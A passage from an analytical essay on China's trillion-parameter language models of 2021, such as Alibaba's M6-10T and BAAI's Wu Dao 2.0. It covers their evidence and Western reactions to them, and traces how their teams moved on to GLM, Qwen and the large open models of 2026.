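This upper limit is less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. The actual compute must have been well below the limit, since the first stage used half the chips and the second was spent mostly on copying. The model was also trained on little data. With eight samples per chip, 15,000 steps would cover at most 61 million samples, while Alibaba's corpus had 420 million passages.

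Lin and colleagues measured log perplexity on that corpus. In the same time, their two-stage model reached a much lower value than one trained at full size from the start, which completed only 1,300 steps in three days. It also reached a lower value than M6-T after the same number of samples. The researchers left open whether lower perplexity would lead to better results on actual tasks, and expected fine-tuning such a large model to be difficult.

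They did test the two-stage method on tasks with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. After equal training time, it had a perplexity of 23.6 on Wikipedia articles, against 26.8 for the same model trained normally. With longer training it reached 16.52, hardly better than the 16.59 of a 350-million-parameter M6, and it was slightly worse than the smaller model at writing summaries. These results support using the method to save training time, but give no reason to expect much from the extra parameters.

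Alibaba nonetheless promoted M6-10T as a practical product. According to Pandaily's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Creates World's Largest AI Pre-Training Model*, the company called it "usable" and said that M6 had more than 40 applications and received hundreds of millions of requests a day. These figures are for M6 in general, and the article does not say which size of model answered the requests. *Key Technologies and Applications of Extremely Large-Scale Multimodal Pre-Trained Model M6* (Lin, Zhou and Yang, April 2022) described the series as in use "in multiple scenarios" and announced a platform for customers. These claims all come from Alibaba. They are plausible for the smaller versions, one of which had already written product captions in the team's tests, but much less so for M6-10T, which was too big to fit in the memory of 512 chips.

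Pandaily also repeats the claim that M6 matched GPT-3's "parameter scale" with 1% of the energy. This seems to refer to a model of GPT-3's size, not to M6-10T. Lin and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training took around 300 GPU-years. The M6-10T run took at most 14 GPU-years, or about 5% of that, and much of the saving came from less training.

### What Wu Dao 2.0 consisted of

Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the Wu Dao project and co-authored the first M6 paper. He gave his fullest public account of Wu Dao 2.0 in an interview on the podcast Eye on AI, *Episode #091*, which is transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022). He said the training data comprised 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 terabytes of English text and 2 terabytes of images, which add up to the advertised 4.9 terabytes. His team trained the largest model on a Sunway supercomputer and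 used ordinary machines for models of 10 and 100 billion parameters.

Wu Dao 2.0's size depended on a program called FastMoE. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the only existing system suited to training trillion-parameter sparse models was tied to Google's own chips and software and unavailable to outsiders. FastMoE works with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and ordinary GPUs. It places experts on different chips, so the number of experts can grow in proportion to the number of chips.

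He said in Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) that FastMoE collects the tokens meant for each expert and processes them together, up to 47 times faster than handling them one by one. This speedup is relative to a naive program, so it does not support Tang's later remark that FastMoE was much faster than Google's system. In July 2021, a month after the launch of Wu Dao 2.0, Tang said FastMoE still lacked Google's tools for balancing load between experts. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on a competing system, notes that results from large-scale training with FastMoE "are not available yet".

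Wu Dao was also the name of a family of projects, several of which are well documented. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes the main ones.

| Part | What it is | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | A way to train language models by having them fill in blanks | Paper, with tests of understanding and writing |
| CogView | A model that draws pictures from text | Paper, code and online demonstration |
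| CPM-2 | Chinese language models, one with 198 billion parameters | Released models, with results on eight Chinese tasks |
| FastMoE | Software for training sparse models | Paper, code and speed tests |
| Wu Dao 2.0, full model | A sparse model with 1.75 trillion parameters | No paper, public weights or test results |

The benchmark records announced at the launch belonged to the smaller models. Du reported at the time that BAAI credited them to "sub-models". At least one of these beat systems from OpenAI and Google at matching English captions to images, and CogView beat DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

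The other demonstrations are harder to attribute to specific models. The Tsinghua article presents a virtual student called Hua Zhibing as a personification of Wu Dao, able to compose music, answer questions and write code. BAAI built her with Tang's company Zhipu.AI and the chatbot company XiaoIce. The article does not specify which model produced her work or how much of it came from XiaoIce's software.

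In the podcast interview, the host, Craig Smith, asked Tang how Wu Dao's performance compared with that of GPT-3 and DALL-E, and whether the number of parameters meant anything. Tang cited CogView's results for the comparison with DALL-E. He said his team had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 "because we cannot get the API". That explains the lack of a head-to-head test, but BAAI could still have run the full model on public benchmarks and compared its scores with those OpenAI had published.

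Tang also said that his team had released more than 20 smaller models. The full model was too expensive to offer online, though partner companies had copied it onto hard disks. Some of the code was not public because it ran only on the supercomputer. Outsiders therefore could not check the full model's abilities.

Tang said that his team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters in June, but not "until convergence", the point where further training brings little improvement. He said they had only wanted to prove that they could build it. He did not say whether the 1.75-trillion-parameter model had converged, or how many tokens it had processed.

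Tang's group soon turned to a smaller model, GLM-130B, which it first tried to train in January 2022. When planning the model, Zeng, Liu and colleagues listed among their challenges that it was "unclear" how to train an accurate model for both English and Chinese. Wu Dao 2.0 had supposedly been such a model, but it evidently had not given them a method they trusted. They chose 130 billion parameters so that the new model could run on a single server with eight chips.

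### The dispute over sparse models

The Yuan 1.0 team objected that nobody had yet used a sparse model for zero-shot or few-shot work, and the ERNIE 3.0 Titan team objected that no sparse model had outperformed dense models.

Yang and colleagues evaluated small sparse models on product captions without fine-tuning, which is a kind of zero-shot test, but they measured only how well the models predicted captions that people had written. OpenAI had shown GPT-3 answering questions from a prompt. Neither Alibaba nor BAAI showed a trillion-parameter model doing the same.

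Sparse models looked poor when compared with dense models by parameter count, but much better when compared by computation. M6-100B only roughly matched a dense model a tenth of its size, but it took about half as long to train. Yang and colleagues also cite Google's experiments as evidence that sparse models do much better than dense ones with equal compute. A developer short of chips would care more about the comparison by computation, but headlines gave total parameter counts, which encouraged readers to compare models by size.

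Wu Dao's engineers were cautious too. Tang told Zeta Alpha that using experts to add parameters to a model did not guarantee better performance, and He said that the general ability of such models was "still unclear". Settling the question would have required training a sparse and a dense model on the same data with the same compute, then testing both on the same tasks. M6-10B and M6-100B came closest to this, but they had different starting points, and the team tested only the dense one on tasks.

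The engineering was useful in itself. Alibaba's team showed how to fit very large models onto a few hundred older chips. In one trial with a 78-billion-parameter M6 on eight V100s, moving half the layers, rather than all of them, to the host computer's memory cut the time per step from 89 seconds to 45. FastMoE was a free program that let researchers train sparse models without Google's hardware. By January 2022 they had several such programs to choose from, including Fairseq and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. An add-on called Tutel made Fairseq up to 40% faster.

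## Western reactions and what became of the models

In June 2021 several Western journalists treated the size of Wu Dao 2.0 as a sign of its ability, although BAAI published no test results for the full model. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, focused more on how many groups were now building such models. Others doubted that the parameter count meant much, and by 2023 some researchers were arguing that Americans overrated Chinese AI in general.

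### Reactions in 2021 and 2022

In the week of the launch, Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described Wu Dao as "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". The evidence was the parameter count and the demonstrations at BAAI's conference, which showed that BAAI had systems for writing poems, drawing pictures and predicting protein shapes, but not that one model did all three. The article gives no test scores. It also says Wu Dao was "trained on" 1.75 trillion parameters, which confuses the model's size with the amount of training.

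Other outlets relied on this report. Engadget had credited GPT-3 with "text indiscernible from human-crafted prose", and that same week Kyle Wiggers applied the same phrase to Wu Dao 2.0 in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. He concluded that the launch showed how much work the United States had to do to "close the AI gap". He based this mostly on government spending plans, which are little evidence of how well a model works. The French programme he cited was worth $1.69 billion, far more than the $53 million the city of Beijing had given BAAI over two years.

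The Next Web's *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021), subtitled "Size isn't everything", was more sceptical and warned that too few details were available for a direct comparison with GPT-3. It still assumed that a model with so many parameters "surely" produced convincing work. Du made the narrower claim that BAAI had "toppled" OpenAI in number of parameters, which the announced figures did support.

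Clark called the trend "model diffusion", meaning that many companies and states were developing GPT-3-style models. VentureBeat reports that his examples included Sberbank in Russia, LightOn in France and Naver in South Korea, though the Russian and French models were smaller. He thought countries cared about this because a model reflects and magnifies the culture in its training text. A list of projects was enough to support his claim, since the claim was about who was building models, not how good they were.

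In *Import AI 247*, Clark (2021) noted that Huawei's team had trained PanGu-α on far fewer tokens than GPT-3, and he pointed out the significance of the Huawei chips. He was less careful about performance, writing that the model did "extraordinarily well" on Chinese benchmarks. Those scores came from the smaller versions, not the 207-billion-parameter model he was describing.

In April 2022, Clark's *Import AI 290* discussed a long Chinese position paper on "big models". He took it as a sign that well-funded researchers with government links wanted to build very large models, whereas in the West private companies built most of them. The paper was weak evidence of anyone's considered plans. Ding and Xiao recount that it had nearly 100 authors and more than ten plagiarised sections, and that journalists suspected senior researchers of giving students as little as a week to write a section.

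That same month, Tsinghua University, BAAI, Alibaba and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab gave better evidence of the ambition itself when they presented BaGuaLu, a sparse model with 14.5 trillion parameters. They had trained it on a Sunway supercomputer, using a system that could handle models with up to 174 trillion parameters.

Some readers of the Engadget article suspected that BAAI had used a mixture-of-experts design to add parameters with little extra compute. The suspicion had some basis, since Wu Dao 2.0 was sparse. In online discussions, they proposed comparing models by training compute or by how well they predicted text. One commenter repeated hearsay that Wu Dao scored well below GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Another replied that outsiders could still infer something about BAAI's money and engineering skill from the parameter count.

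### The models in Washington

American politicians were already calling for more spending on AI before Wu Dao 2.0 appeared, and Wiggers used the model to support their case. His VentureBeat article mentions that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged lawmakers in March 2021 to double the research budget every year until it reached $32 billion. In May a Senate panel approved the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to authorise more than $110 billion for research.

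On 19 September 2023 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, submitted written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He named PanGu-α as an example of China's difficulties, since Huawei appeared to have used much less computing power than best practice would recommend. His first recommendation was to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities".

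This was an expert witness's view, not a government assessment. It came almost a year after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. No known public document connects those controls with the 2021 models.

### Ding and Xiao's survey

Ding's testimony drew on the study he had published with Jenny Xiao of Columbia University in April 2023. Ding and Xiao examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, comparing their developers, funding, data, compute, benchmark results and access rules. They also interviewed researchers at leading laboratories and read Chinese press and social media discussions. They say they chose the most significant models by parameter count and training compute, but the sample also includes ConSERT, a model with 345 million parameters that took a few minutes to train on one chip.

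They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones. One of their two reasons was that larger models usually perform better, so size could serve as a rough proxy for ability, and several Chinese models were larger than GPT-3. This is weak support, because PanGu-α was one of their examples and they report that Huawei cut the model's training short.

The second reason was better. Some Chinese teams had tested their models in English or translated the prompts, and an English version of Baidu's 10-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. But that model was much smaller than GPT-3, so its record is weak evidence of the giant models' abilities.

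Ding and Xiao also found that some Chinese developers had matched GPT-3's training compute. They cite Inspur's figure for Yuan, which is higher than GPT-3's only because it includes recomputation. For Titan, they cite an estimate by Baidu's researchers that training would take 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 3,634 petaflop/s-days, almost the same as GPT-3. Baidu published its test results before training had finished, so the tested version had presumably used less compute.

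The compute figures in the survey's main table are unreliable. The figure for Titan is less than a seventh of the one in the text, and the figure for GLM-130B is about a seventh of what the rule of six implies. The table lists 96 chips for GLM-130B, but its builders used 768, perhaps because Ding and Xiao counted each eight-chip server as a single chip. For ERNIE 3.0, the table lists 2.4 × 10^18 operations, but 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens imply about 2.25 × 10^22. These errors don't change the broader finding. With the right number of chips, GLM-130B is a better example than Yuan of a Chinese model that matched GPT-3's compute.

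To learn about access, Ding and Xiao applied to use four services in January 2023: Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B, BAAI's Wu Dao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform. Inspur and the GLM team asked applicants to describe their background and intended use, while BAAI and Baidu did not. Ding and Xiao call these the only publicly accessible models at the time, though people could also download smaller versions of PanGu-α.

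Ding and Xiao's survey found some discussion of ethics or governance for 12 of the 26 models, mostly about bias, misuse or environmental harm. This challenged a common belief that Chinese developers ignored ethics. Clark, for example, had written in March 2021 that Chinese papers typically lacked discussion of bias. The Yuan paper reports that the model, when given a prompt about patriarchy, wrote that fertility was the basis of women's social status. Ding and Xiao warn against taking such passages at face value, since developers can write about a risk without reducing it.

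Ding and Xiao discuss Zhejiang Lab, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory when they consider the role of the state. Zhejiang's provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Ding and Xiao thought this "big science" approach might suit expensive models better than ordinary research grants.

They judged Wu Dao 2.0 "overhyped". English-language reports had implied that a single model could do everything from writing to protein folding, but the release was a series of models that included Alibaba's M6. Differences in prompts also made some comparisons with GPT-3 doubtful. Ding said more bluntly in an interview two months later, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), that "now nobody talks about Wu Dao 2.0".

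### The argument that China was years behind

In June 2023 Ding, Xiao and the policy researcher Helen Toner wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They recount that in May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing that regulation might slow American companies to China's benefit. They replied that Chinese developers already faced tighter political and economic limits than American ones, so an inflated view of China should not stop Congress from regulating.

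In his testimony, Ding quotes the article's central claim that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. The authors blamed China's reliance on Western laboratories for new ideas, censorship, a shortage of good Chinese text and dependence on foreign chips. They counted 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips.

The estimate of "years" differs sharply from "not far behind", the phrase two of the same authors had published in April. Ding's interview helps explain the difference. He estimated that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to produce models as capable as GPT-3. Counting from May 2020, the first such models would have appeared in late 2021 at the earliest, so he evidently did not consider PanGu-α or Wu Dao 2.0 equal to GPT-3. By 2023 the standard for comparison had also risen to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback on its answers.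 Ding had seen no Chinese paper on using this technique for a large language model.

PanGu-α only partly supports the point about chips. Huawei's team took away half of the chips midway through the training run, possibly because of a shortage, but it may also have had other priorities.

Ding also argued in his testimony that China was better at inventing technology than at spreading it through the economy. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, into these two categories. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, against 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. Most of his other evidence concerned older technologies, such as cloud computing, so applying the pattern to language models was a forecast.

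### From Wu Dao to GLM, and from M6 to Qwen

Teams from the 2021 projects went on to build much more widely used models. Tang Jie had worked on both trillion-parameter projects, Wu Dao 2.0 and M6. Several others listed on the first M6 paper, by Lin and colleagues, later worked on Qwen, Alibaba's current family of models.

| Person | Role in 2021 | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Led Wu Dao; corresponding author of M6 | Chief scientist of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models |
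| Lin Junyang | First author of M6 and M6-10T | Headed Qwen from 2022; resigned in March 2026 |
| Zhou Jingren | Co-author of M6 | Technology chief of Alibaba Cloud and head of the laboratory that makes Qwen |
| Zhou Chang | Co-author of M6 | Technical lead of Qwen; moved to ByteDance in 2024 |
| Yang Hongxia | Corresponding author of M6 | Left Alibaba during a wave of departures that began in 2022 |

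Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, predates Wu Dao and did not grow out of it. In a speech translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang dates the company to 2019, when his Tsinghua group stopped working on knowledge graphs to concentrate on large models. Wu Dao, which the same group led with BAAI's backing, began a year later. In March 2021, according to He's article for Synced, BAAI was discussing applications of its models with Zhipu, Alibaba and others.

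The clearest technical legacy of these models is GLM, a training method in which a model learns by filling in blanks in text. In the *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* interview, Tang said his team chose it for Wu Dao because it combined the strengths of models built to understand text and models built to generate it. The team used it again for GLM-130B. Zhipu still uses the name, and in July 2025 it released GLM-4.5 for programming and multi-step tasks. The name alone, however, does not show that its current models are still trained this way.

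Alibaba's M6 is linked to its later Qwen models mainly by the people who worked on both. Lin joined the company in 2019, straight from Peking University, where he had studied linguistics and computer science. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), Alibaba merged its language and vision teams into a new laboratory in late 2022 and put him in charge of Qwen. The company launched Tongyi Qianwen, its first model under Qwen's Chinese name, in April 2023. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) describes that model as closed and says the openly released Qwen began as a side project.

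Lin therefore links M6 to Qwen, but he did not create Qwen's success alone. Caixin credits Zhou Jingren with the policy of open release. Qwen also did not continue M6's pursuit of size. Lin recalled in 2026 that his team had used a model with 1.8 billion parameters for cheap experiments, and that he released it after a younger colleague argued that students could not afford to run anything bigger. In *核心概念*, a guide to the main concepts of the Qwen models, the team writes that it "reintroduced" mixture-of-experts models with Qwen3. The larger of the two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models has 235 billion parameters, with 22 billion active per token, and is far smaller than M6-10T.

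The builders later spoke modestly about their position. In January 2022 Tang said his team was still learning from American and European experts. He described three stages: following GPT-3 and DALL-E, then building something comparable, and finally building the best. At a meeting four years later, he warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", noting that China's open models were easy to see while most American ones were closed. Lin estimated at the same meeting that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said that meeting delivery requirements used most of China's computing power, leaving little for research.

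### Trillions of parameters again

By 2026 Chinese developers were again competing over size. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. Kimi's page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters and, rounding up, calls it the first open "3T-class" model. According to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026), K3 overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, as the largest model whose parameters anyone can download. Within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion.

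K3 is 1.6 times the size of Wu Dao 2.0 but just over a quarter the size of M6-10T. It is also sparse. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explanation of how Moonshot trained it, gives 104.2 billion active parameters per token, less than 4% of the total. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 needs less training compute per token than GPT-3, which used all 175 billion of its parameters.

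The article argues that developers no longer need to prove they can train a model of this size, and that the hard part now is training it efficiently and getting good results. In 2021, Tang's team partly trained a 100-trillion-parameter model just to show that it could.

Moonshot did not disclose how many chips it used to train K3, which kind they were or how many tokens the model processed, so K3's training compute is as hard to calculate as Wu Dao's. Unlike Wu Dao, however, K3 is open to outside testing. *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数* (Yang, 2026) reports that the company released the parameters and a technical report on 27 July. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it beat every other model in its tests.

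Many people also use these models, including at American companies. Recode China AI counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models from the website Hugging Face by January 2026, and over 180,000 adapted versions. According to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax lead the usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Download counts overstate the number of users because they include automated and repeated downloads, but no comparable count exists for the full Wu Dao 2.0.

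The alarm of 2021 looks more accurate as a forecast than as a description of the models at the time. Wiggers and Engadget had no evidence that Wu Dao matched GPT-3, and its size alone did not show that it did. But Chinese laboratories did later become serious competitors. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that they have narrowed the gap with the best Western models and developed techniques that are now standard in the industry. Companies led this advance, contrary to what Clark expected in 2022, when he emphasised researchers with government links.

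Dismissing the 2021 models was reasonable, but some of the broader claims did not hold up. Ding said in June 2023 that open-source methods of spreading AI "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". The public could already download GLM-130B, and Alibaba began releasing Qwen openly that August. The estimated lag of "years, not months" did not last either. The commission describes R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, as "near-frontier".

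Other parts of the sceptics' case still have support inside China. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, said in January 2026 that Chinese teams could reproduce a proven method within months but that too few people took risks on new ones. He also named chip production as a main bottleneck. Worldwide downloads do not resolve Ding's argument about diffusion, because they do not show how many Chinese factories and small businesses use the models.
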